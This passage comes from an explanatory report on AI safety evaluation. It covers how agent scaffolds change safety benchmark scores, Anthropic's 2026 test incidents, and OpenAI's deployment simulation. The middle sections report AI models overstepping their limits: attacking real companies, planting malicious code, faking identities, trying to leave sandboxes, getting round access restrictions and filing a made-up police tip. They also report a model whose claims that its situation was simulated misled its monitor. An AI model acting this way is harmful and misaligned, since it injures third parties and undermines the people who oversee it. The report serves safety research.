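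## An experiment on 60,112 test runs: the same models in different scaffolds

People outside a lab usually can't inspect its internal configuration, but they can build several configurations around the same public model and compare them. Gringras (2026) did this with six models and four configurations in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. Every configuration got the same questions, so any difference in the scores comes from the configuration rather than from how people use a product.

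*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), an early account of Gringras's work, traces the idea to an exercise in late 2024. American, British and Singaporean government testers ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results because their software read the answers differently and set different limits on length.

Gringras published the study in March 2026 and had heavily corrected it by October. The figures below come from the October version unless otherwise noted.

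### Six models in four configurations

The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each got 2,617 questions from four standard safety benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about people in a short passage. When the passage doesn't contain the answer, the model should choose "unknown" instead of relying on a stereotype. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer with a popular falsehood. In the sycophancy benchmark, the user makes their own view clear before asking for the model's opinion. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, and tests whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous.

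In the direct configuration, the model got each question in a single API call. The other three configurations were scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model reason, call a tool, read the result and continue, for up to five rounds. The tools here were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question itself.
- The multi-agent scaffold has the model write an answer, which a second copy of the model then checks for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The first copy can revise its answer once.
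- Map-reduce has the model split the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, answer one sub-question each, and a final call, the reducer, combines their answers.

The design called for 62,808 responses. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, mostly because they were empty or came from the wrong model, which left 60,112.

Software scored the three multiple-choice benchmarks by comparing the letter the model chose with the answer key. Gemini 3 Flash judged the responses to XSTest and OR-Bench, about 19% of the total. Gringras first removed text that could reveal to this judge which model or scaffold had produced a response.

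Gringras also pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and the main statistical methods before collecting the data. This makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Gringras lists the departures from the plan, such as adding Mistral and using a different main statistical model, and reports failed predictions, including one that scaffolds would make no difference on TruthfulQA, where map-reduce did the most damage.

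### Small averages and larger effects underneath

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct responses were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3.

Gringras describes the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds as equivalent to direct calls within 2 points, a margin chosen as the smallest difference that might plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Equivalence requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the change to lie between −2 and +2. The interval was −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for the multi-agent scaffold. Both intervals exclude zero, so the scaffolds probably lowered the average slightly, but by too little to matter under the registered margin.

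This is a stronger result than finding no significant difference, which can just mean the test was too small. With 100 questions per configuration, a drop from 75% to 65% would usually not be statistically significant.

The averages are less reassuring when separated by benchmark. These are the changes in percentage points, using only the questions with a valid response in both configurations:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
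|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Only four of these twelve changes meet the 2-point standard. The multi-agent scaffold's average change is close to zero because its gain on TruthfulQA offset most of its loss on BBQ, a bias benchmark. A lab that cared about bias would therefore have been wrong to treat the scaffold as harmless.

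"Safety" also covers quite different things here. On BBQ, the multi-agent scaffold did slightly better than direct calls when the passage lacked the answer. When the passage contained it, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, probably because the critic, which was checking for bias, led the model to abandon correct answers. Customers would find these errors annoying, but they are a different problem from a model relying on stereotypes.

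The gain on refusals is ambiguous too. Three quarters of those 500 requests are harmless, so a model that answered all of them, including the dangerous ones, would score 75%. The models scored 74.5% in direct calls. A scaffold can therefore raise this score by making a model more compliant in general.

Gringras converts map-reduce's 7.3-point loss into a "number needed to harm" of 14, or one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions. This figure applies only to the experiment's mix of questions. If 80% of a product's traffic resembled the refusal benchmark, 10% resembled BBQ and 10% resembled TruthfulQA, map-reduce would raise the average score by 2.6 points, based on the changes in the table.

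### Opposite effects on sycophancy

The effect of map-reduce also depended on the model. The first column of figures below gives the change across all benchmarks, in percentage points. The other two show how often the model resisted agreeing with the user.

| Model | Overall change under map-reduce | Resisted sycophancy, direct | Resisted sycophancy, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
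| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | No valid data | No valid data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% |

Under map-reduce, Opus's score on sycophancy fell by 16.8 points and Llama's rose by 18.8. With about 500 questions per model, both changes are more than five standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain them. The changes for the other three models are small enough to be noise. The average over all five models barely changed, so anyone who saw only that average would conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy.

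A company that used direct tests to choose the least sycophantic model would have picked Opus. In a map-reduce product, however, GPT-5.2 would have resisted sycophancy 13.6 percentage points more often than Opus.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama did so in about a quarter. Across the five models, the final answer was sycophantic 74.6% of the time when the sub-questions contained such details and 60.3% when they didn't. Opus may have passed more of the user's views on to its workers because it split the questions up more thoroughly, though DeepSeek repeated these details even more often and fell by only 4.2 points. The questions that led models to mention politics may have invited sycophancy anyway.

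Gemini has no sycophancy figures because all 2,000 of its responses on that benchmark came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The early account reported a score of 6.0% for Gemini, the lowest of the six, so one version's result appeared under another's name, as with Llama 4's leaderboard score. It also reported that all three scaffolds improved the average by more than 2 points. In the October version, only the multi-agent scaffold has a clear benefit.

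### How map-reduce loses the answer options

An invented question in the style of BBQ shows what can go wrong. In the passage, Robert and Margaret both applied for an accounting job, and the question is which of them was bad with numbers. The options are (A) Robert, (B) Not answerable and (C) Margaret. The answer is B because the passage has no information about how good either of them was with numbers.

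In map-reduce, the first call gets all of this and writes two sub-questions: what does the passage say about each applicant's skill with numbers, and who is bad with numbers, Robert or Margaret? The second worker gets only its own sub-question, without the passage or the option "Not answerable", so it may guess Margaret. The reducer then gets the original question, the three options and the workers' answers, and picks a letter. If it relies on the second worker's answer, it picks C, although the same model might easily have chosen B when asked directly.

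Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the runs started with visible answer options, and the reducer received them again at the end. Only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers contained any answer options. On BBQ, DeepSeek picked the stereotyped person in 2.7% of its answers in direct calls and 28.9% under map-reduce.

Longer reasoning alone does not seem to cause the loss. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length in a single call, with the options still in view, their scores on 200 questions changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. Under map-reduce, their scores on the same questions fell by 5.5 to 30 points.

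In another test, Gringras added the answer options back to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them, and gave five models 200 questions each from BBQ and TruthfulQA. GPT-5.2 got 176 right in direct calls, 146 under ordinary map-reduce and 158 under map-reduce with the options restored, so it regained 12 of the 30 answers it had lost, or 40%. Opus, DeepSeek and Mistral regained more, up to 91% of the loss, while Llama regained none of its 7.5-point loss.

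Missing options therefore probably explain much of the loss for four of the models. The estimate isn't exact, because the new instruction may have helped by itself and Gringras collected these responses in a separate run. The workers still lacked the rest of the question, which could account for some of the remaining loss.

The same problem could occur outside the test. Customers rarely give a chatbot lettered options, but they do write requests such as "choose one of these three suppliers, or tell me if none of them qualifies", and map-reduce could drop the last part. A developer can check for this without running a benchmark, by saving the text that reaches each worker and looking for important omissions. xAI could have used a similar method to find the stray instructions in Grok's input.

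### Multiple-choice and open-ended scores

Gringras also tested whether the format of a question changes the result. Five models answered the same 220 questions, first by choosing from a list of options and then in their own words. Two of the five question sets were controls that don't measure safety: factual questions about AI, and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
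|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, the models scored about 5 to 20 points higher in the open format. A list of options may encourage sycophancy by including the user's opinion among the answers, whereas a model writing freely can discuss several views. On MMLU the list helps, because the model only has to recognise the correct option.

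The format can also change which model scores best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic in multiple choice, and Opus was in open answers. If a lab tests with multiple choice and then releases a chatbot, its published score may be a poor guide to how the chatbot behaves with customers, even if the model and system prompt stay the same.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring. Software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, but a language model judged the open-ended ones. If the judge were lenient in general, scores on the two controls should have risen too, and they didn't. But the judge used different instructions for each benchmark, so it could still have been too lenient on sycophancy. The audits of the open-ended scoring also relied on language models, and Gringras acknowledges that blinded re-scoring by humans would be a stronger check.

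Open answers raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, while map-reduce lowered them. The early account combined the two sets of results and concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding," which can't be quite right because the effects go in opposite directions. The difference may come from the last step, since a judge can accept "the passage doesn't say" as a good open answer, but a reducer has to turn whatever the workers wrote into a letter. The October version treats a shared cause as a hypothesis. It also notes that the format experiment never removed options from the workers, since every call contained the full question.

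The gap on BBQ also shrank between versions, from 16.2 points to 4.8. The early account reported a multiple-choice score of 83.0%. The open-ended score was 99.2% in both versions.

### Changing only the instructions

Each scaffold has its own prompts, so the main experiment can't separate the effect of extra calls from the effect of the instructions in those calls. Gringras therefore ran a further test that kept the number of calls fixed and changed the wording. The instructions in the later calls ranged from passing the answer along to looking aggressively for bias or, on TruthfulQA, for common misconceptions.

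The aggressive wording lowered accuracy on 300 BBQ questions for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and up to 22.0 for Mistral. It raised accuracy on 300 TruthfulQA questions by 0.4 to 18.7 points. The extra calls changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points for every model when the instructions were minimal. The wording of the instructions evidently mattered more than the number of calls.

The aggressive review made models less accurate but not necessarily more prejudiced, because it pushed them towards answering "cannot be determined" even when the passage gave the answer. The early account's heading for this result, "Adding 'review for bias' to your pipeline makes bias worse", is therefore misleading. In a smaller test with DeepSeek, Gringras added a third agent to choose between the original answer and the reviewer's. This agent reversed 26 of the reviewer's 29 mistaken corrections and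 introduced no new errors.

These results are weaker evidence than the main ones. The registered plan called for new questions, but all 600 also appear in the main experiment, and the October version does not apply the planned statistical tests. It calls the results descriptive, whereas the March version called them confirmatory.

Two earlier cases show that instructions alone can change a model's behaviour. Grok's political answers shifted when its published prompts changed, and one line about length lowered Claude's score on an evaluation. Neither test measured safety as Gringras defines it, so they don't give a lab a rule for predicting how its next prompt will affect a model.

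A system prompt can also stop a scaffold from working. Gringras tried the benchmark's restrictive instructions with a scaffold called the Recursive Language Model, which lets a model call itself on parts of its input. Both the benchmark and the scaffold needed the system prompt, and in all ten cases with GPT-5.2, the benchmark's instructions kept the scaffold from operating normally.

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) found much larger effects from scaffold design. Its software generated and selected multi-agent scaffolds over many rounds. When it searched for safe scaffolds, it raised safety benchmark scores by an average of 79.4% in relative terms, such as from 40% to about 72%. In another mode, it produced especially vulnerable scaffolds. These results are compatible with Gringras's small averages, because the search was meant to find unusual designs and Gringras tested ordinary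 ones.

How users phrase a request also matters, which is a usage effect in the terms used earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the type of input, its perspective and how certain the user sounds all measurably affect sycophancy.

Gringras's experiment provides much less evidence about tools. ReAct was the only scaffold with tools, and the model used one in only 3,517 of 14,441 logged ReAct runs. The other three quarters were effectively single calls with extra instructions. To isolate the effect of tool access, a tester would have to run ReAct's instructions with and without working tools. None of the three tools could bring in outside text, so the experiment can't show how a model behaves when it reads web pages or strangers' posts.

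### Why 0.5% of the variance can still matter

The type of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variance in the results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The scaffold figure is small mainly because of how the calculation works, so it doesn't show that scaffolds hardly matter.

Each response counts as 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. About 73.7% were safe overall, so the variance of a single response is 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194. The four configurations averaged 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, and the variance of those averages is about 0.00086. That is 0.4% of the variance of a single response, close to the study's figure. Even if map-reduce had lowered the safe rate by 20 points, the scaffold would have explained only about 3% of the variance. Most of the variance comes from whether a model passes or fails a particular question, which a configuration's average can't account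 for.

The 0.5% also leaves out effects that cancel. With map-reduce, Opus's score on sycophancy fell and Llama's rose, so the two changes offset each other in the average and add almost nothing to the 0.5%. But a company that deploys one model gets that model's full change. The largest gap was in DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA, which differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst configurations.

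This is the reason to test each configuration separately, which takes a modest number of questions. Gringras calculates that 500 questions per configuration give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5.8 percentage points from a 90% safe rate.

### Whether one overall safety score is reliable

A lab might still want to average each model's results into a single safety score. Gringras used a generalizability coefficient, a measure from educational testing, to estimate how reliable such a score would be. The coefficient is the share of the variation in overall scores that reflects lasting differences between models rather than the particular benchmarks and scaffolds tested. A coefficient of 1 means the models' relative scores would stay the same on a new set of benchmarks and scaffolds, while 0 means the scores would be no help in predicting how the models would compare on that set.

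The estimate was 0.251, but it is very uncertain because the calculation had only five models and four benchmarks. The 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, which covers almost everything from useless to very good. If 0.251 is right, about a quarter of the variation reflects the models themselves, which is too little to justify choosing one model over another. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, and using all six models with a method that allows for missing data gives 0.37, but both intervals still start at zero.

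These data can't establish that an overall score is reliable, but they don't show that it is worthless either. The early account estimated the reliability at 0.000 and called separate reporting "a mathematical necessity", which was too strong even then, since the interval reached 0.752. Gringras projects that a larger test with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would have a reliability of about 0.51. A lab that already knows which model and scaffold it will release can avoid the problem by testing that combination.

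### How far to trust the results

Gringras is the study's only author and built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. Small choices about prompts and how to read answers could have favoured Opus. Leaving Opus out reduces map-reduce's average loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points, which is still far too large to be chance. The 0.8-point losses for the other two scaffolds shrink slightly and are no longer statistically significant. Even if the software favoured Opus, Opus still had the largest overall loss of any model under map-reduce.

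Part of that loss comes from answers the software couldn't read, which the study counts as unsafe. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, unreadable answers from Opus rose from 0.3% in direct calls to 5.7% under map-reduce. Its score fell by 14.7 points if unreadable answers count as failures and by 10.7 if they don't. The first figure is more relevant to a product that needs a readable answer, and the second comes closer to measuring the model's judgement.

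Other scoring choices had even larger effects. Llama 4 tends to write out its reasoning before it answers, so Gringras's software takes the last answer in each response rather than the first. This rule alone raised Llama's accuracy on one set of BBQ questions from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side test of commercial frameworks, a bug made the software read the word "I" as answer option I, which widened the gap between two frameworks to 48 points. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw responses, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points. Labs score their own tests with similar software, and an error of this kind could easily be mistaken for a difference between two builds.

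The results on the judged benchmark are the least certain. GPT-5.2 rescored a sample of 198 responses and agreed with the original scores 90% of the time overall, but agreement on refusals was only moderate after correcting for chance.

The benchmarks are also rough proxies for the harms that worry labs. The sycophancy questions measure whether a model agrees with a stated opinion, so a model could pass them and still praise users as excessively as GPT-4o did in April 2025. Gringras did not test help with weapons, deception or hacking. He argues that if these well-understood measures are sensitive to configuration, tests of more dangerous behaviour may be too. That is a good reason to check them, but it doesn't show how large any change would be or in which direction.

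Gringras wrote simple, standard scaffolds for the experiment. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex are much more elaborate. ReAct's loss of 0.8 points was also measured mostly on single calls with no outside access, so it is weak evidence that a model which passes its tests in direct calls will behave as well inside one of those products.

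## Anthropic's 2026 test incidents: more access and fewer safeguards than the public gets

The tools in Gringras's experiment couldn't reach anything outside the test. Anthropic meant to isolate its cybersecurity tests in the same way, but in 2026 it found seven runs in which Claude models had reached the open internet and attacked real organisations' systems. The models lacked some of the safeguards in the versions customers use.

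In most of the earlier cases, customers ran into faults that internal tests had missed. Anthropic's 2026 tests exposed behaviour that most customers may never see, so it is hard to tell how much of it matters outside the lab.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Anthropic's generally available models come with safeguards called classifiers, which block prohibited activity such as writing malware. Testers who measure how well a model can hack switch the classifiers off, as other red-teamers do, because they would hide the model's ability. Anthropic later ran the records of three incidents through the classifiers of three newer models, and every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, while processing the instructions.

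According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company needs to know what the underlying model can do in order to design suitable safeguards, but testing it this way is safe only in a properly contained environment.

Labs sometimes go further and test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety training. Anthropic did not use them in these tests, so any restraint the models had learned in training should still have applied.

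Some real users also work without these safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions partners who have access to Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most powerful models, with no cyber safeguards. The test configuration is fairly close to the product these partners use.

### Seven runs on the open internet

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment.

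Neither company noticed until July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents. It found a fourth in August, among transcripts that the first search had missed.

| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had nearly the same name, and read and altered its data |
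| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious code that 15 outside systems ran, then entered one security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its assigned target shut down |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Attacked an outside system after trying repeatedly to abandon an exercise it could not finish |

A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* explains that the models had not "escaped", since the connection was already open. In September, Irregular confirmed that breaches involving OpenAI, Meta and Google models came from the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concluded that the problem was supplier management and that the models had done what they were asked to do in the exercise. The shared fault explains how the models reached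 the internet but not what they did there, and by then Anthropic had abandoned a view of its own models similar to Constantin's.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On July 30, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the test.) It wrote that the models had arguably been reasonable to treat real systems as part of a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, had stopped once it recognised a real company.

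A month later, Anthropic still blamed poor operational security but also faulted the models for motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on September 9, went further, describing the models' behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. It also said the July account had relied too heavily on what Claude claimed to believe.

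The evidence for this was strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's responses had clearly identified only about 1% as coming from real systems.

Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned the plan only when a line in the output explicitly stated that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

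Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated it as covered by the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate at which the model engaged with the target from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

The research model's decision to stop, which the July report described as encouraging, was weak grounds for optimism because it came from a single run. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

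September's explanation fits the evidence better than July's, but the configuration still mattered. The prompts contained a false statement about internet access and set no limits on where the models could look. When Anthropic added a reminder of the exercise's limits to the Mythos 5 replay, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came right before its next action and 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment.

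### An incident where internet access was deliberate

In a separate incident that month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

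Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the true rate for that exercise could be from about 11% to 35%.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI had reviewed 122 runs of the same challenge across several models and found such actions in 10 of them. If those runs include the Mythos 5 runs already counted, the other models took such actions in one of their 79 runs, compared with nine of 43 for Mythos 5. AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but so large a difference suggests that something about Mythos 5 contributed too.

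### Repeating the incidents in simulation

Anthropic built simulated versions of these situations to compare its models. One gave the model a hacking exercise it could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system. Another set of simulations gave the model ordinary software, data or infrastructure work it could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

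| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in other coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic reports 150 runs of the hacking exercise. If that means 150 for each model, chance could easily explain the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but not the difference between either of them and Mythos 5.

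Anthropic presents the two newer models as an improvement, and they are clearly better than Mythos 5. Their hacking results are less encouraging when compared with those of older models. Opus 4.7, which did the most serious damage in the incidents reported in July, had a lower hacking rate than either of them, though the difference was not much larger than chance could explain.

The models also rank differently in the two scenarios. Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in a third of the hacking runs but never tried to leave its sandbox in the coding runs. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in Anthropic's own figures. If a rate from one simulation predicts the next so poorly, it can't be a good estimate of how the model behaves in public.

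The hacking rates are probably also too high because an automated auditor, software that tried to draw out bad behaviour, ran the simulations. Anthropic doesn't know how often customers' work produces the same conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear limits.

In every severely harmful run, the model also stated that some part of the situation was fake, which was true. In 24% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the infrastructure was real but concluded that the people were bots or actors. One could argue that an attack on an imaginary person is no evidence of danger to a real one.

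Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reject that argument after running AISI's own simulated repeats. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They also found similar problems in other companies' models, and recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 had given the same excuse on the real internet, and a model that behaves well only when it thinks a situation is real can do harm when it mistakes a real situation for a simulation.

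### The version of Mythos 5 that staff preferred

Anthropic's pre-release checks had not predicted misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting evidence about whether it was real.

Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the second, which staff found much more usable. The first version's training included some early tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The second version's training left out those tasks and penalized unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as intended, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

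Anthropic now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a copy of the model from midway through training a broader set of such tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. The result supports the general approach, but it doesn't prove that the version Anthropic turned down would have avoided the incidents, because the experiment used more of these tasks.

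As with GPT-4o, people preferred a version that had a fault they weren't testing for. An employee who wants a job finished will usually like a model that keeps trying and asks fewer questions. That persistence is dangerous when the model can finish only by breaking into someone else's system, but few employees would run into that situation in a working day.

### What the search of 481 million transcripts covered

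After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

This is reassuring about Anthropic's testing and training, but it is not evidence about public use. The company lists transcripts from its red team, non-cyber evaluations, reinforcement learning and subagents (copies of a model that work on part of a larger job), "and more", but doesn't mention customers' conversations. It also compared biased reasoning across its "production models", meaning models it has released, but it used simulated scenarios instead of live traffic.

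The search could also miss harm that left no sign of internet access, such as a model deleting files inside a company's own network. It was designed to find serious cases, so its result does not rule out many smaller ones, some of which Anthropic reported a month later.

### The false police tip and other unintended actions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits in its tool for reading web pages. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and considered these cases significantly less severe than the hacking incidents.

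In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic sells to businesses and developers, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, on a page about an unsolved murder, it used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page contained no description of the killer.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The headline of Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) mentions only the ban on destructive submissions. A clearer instruction might well have prevented the tip, but a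 model shouldn't need to be told not to invent a witness statement.

The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. The test had produced a clear warning about a model already on sale, but nobody at Anthropic knew about it until September 28, when the company found the tip in its test logs, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

This case is probably more relevant to customers than the hacking incidents are. Someone who lets Claude operate a web browser gives it much the same permissions as the test did, and a malware classifier probably wouldn't block a false statement. The main difference is that customers normally choose the website and the task. But one bad form from an unknown number of test runs isn't enough to estimate how often a customer's agent would invent facts to fill in a field.

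### What carries over to public use

Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs when an auditor was trying to provoke it, and took unsanctioned actions in 21% of AISI's runs. In Anthropic's July review, six of 141,006 runs across all the models involved led to a break-in, although many of the 141,006 may never have had an open connection. Each figure applies to a particular task and set of permissions, and none is a rate for public use.

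To get from such a test to public harm, a lab needs two more numbers:

public rate = how often the situation arises × how often the model does harm in it × how often the safeguards fail to stop it

Suppose one customer session in 100,000 gives the model an impossible task and an open route into someone else's system. If the model tries to take that route 33% of the time and the safeguards stop 95% of its attempts, harm occurs in about one public session in 6 million. A partner who uses the model for security work without safeguards might face the same situation in one session out of 100, and would see harm in about one session in 300. That rate is 20,000 times higher, although the model's tendency is the same.

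Anthropic thinks the misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for attacks on outside companies. But Anthropic's own sandbox simulations involved ordinary coding work, and it concluded from them that the behaviour "is not unique to cyber settings". A milder version of the same situation arises when a programmer's agent lacks permission to finish a job. The prompt would not mention a hacking exercise, so the cyber classifiers may not trigger as early as they did on the incident records.

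### The case for testing both ways

By contrast, a clean result with the safeguards on can hide how often a model attempts serious harm. Suppose the safeguards stop 99% of attempts and a lab runs 100 tests. A model that attempts serious harm in 82% of them has about a 44% chance of producing no successful attacks, while a model that attempts it in 31% has about a 73% chance. A lab that counted only successful attacks could easily mistake the first model for the second, and would learn the difference only when someone used the model without the safeguards or found a way around them.

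Testing without safeguards shows the difference and how heavily the lab depends on its safeguards, which helps it decide whether to offer a model to partners who won't have them.

The lab can't estimate the public rate by combining that result with a safeguard's record on other models, because a safeguard may work much better on one model than on another. Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent work with fewer interruptions, has a classifier to block dangerous actions. Anthropic tested the classifier on the incident records and found that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic expects it would have prevented harm in the first two cases but not reliably in the third.

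A model can also weaken the safeguard that monitors it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterward, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too. A lab therefore has to test each model both with and without the safeguards it will ship with.

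In July, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the incidents. Its September tests support this for the cyber classifiers of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The tests don't show whether the safeguards sold with Opus 4.7 in April would have blocked the incidents, because Anthropic did not report testing those safeguards.

Both kinds of test have become harder to run realistically. In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders, but customers' agents still use the live internet, so the tests now differ from public use in another way. Anthropic can replace real websites with simulated ones, but a model might detect the simulation and behave differently.

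## OpenAI's Deployment Simulation: forecasting public behaviour before release

Anthropic's testers deliberately put its models in situations where they were likely to misbehave, so the failure rates they found are a poor guide to what ordinary customers will see. OpenAI has tried to estimate the public rate directly, using a method called Deployment Simulation. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI has it reply to real conversations that people had with the current model, and uses the rate of bad replies as a forecast. After release, it measures the rate in live traffic in the same way to check the forecast.

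Williams and colleagues tested the method on four versions of GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's reasoning model. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying details. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company has used the simulations to find blind spots in its other tests and to inform release decisions.

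### From an old conversation to a forecast

A forecast takes five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it. The part that remains is called a prefix.
2. Give each prefix to the new model, in an environment as close as possible to the live product, and record its reply.
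3. Have software audit the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Write grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, freeze them, and use them to count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
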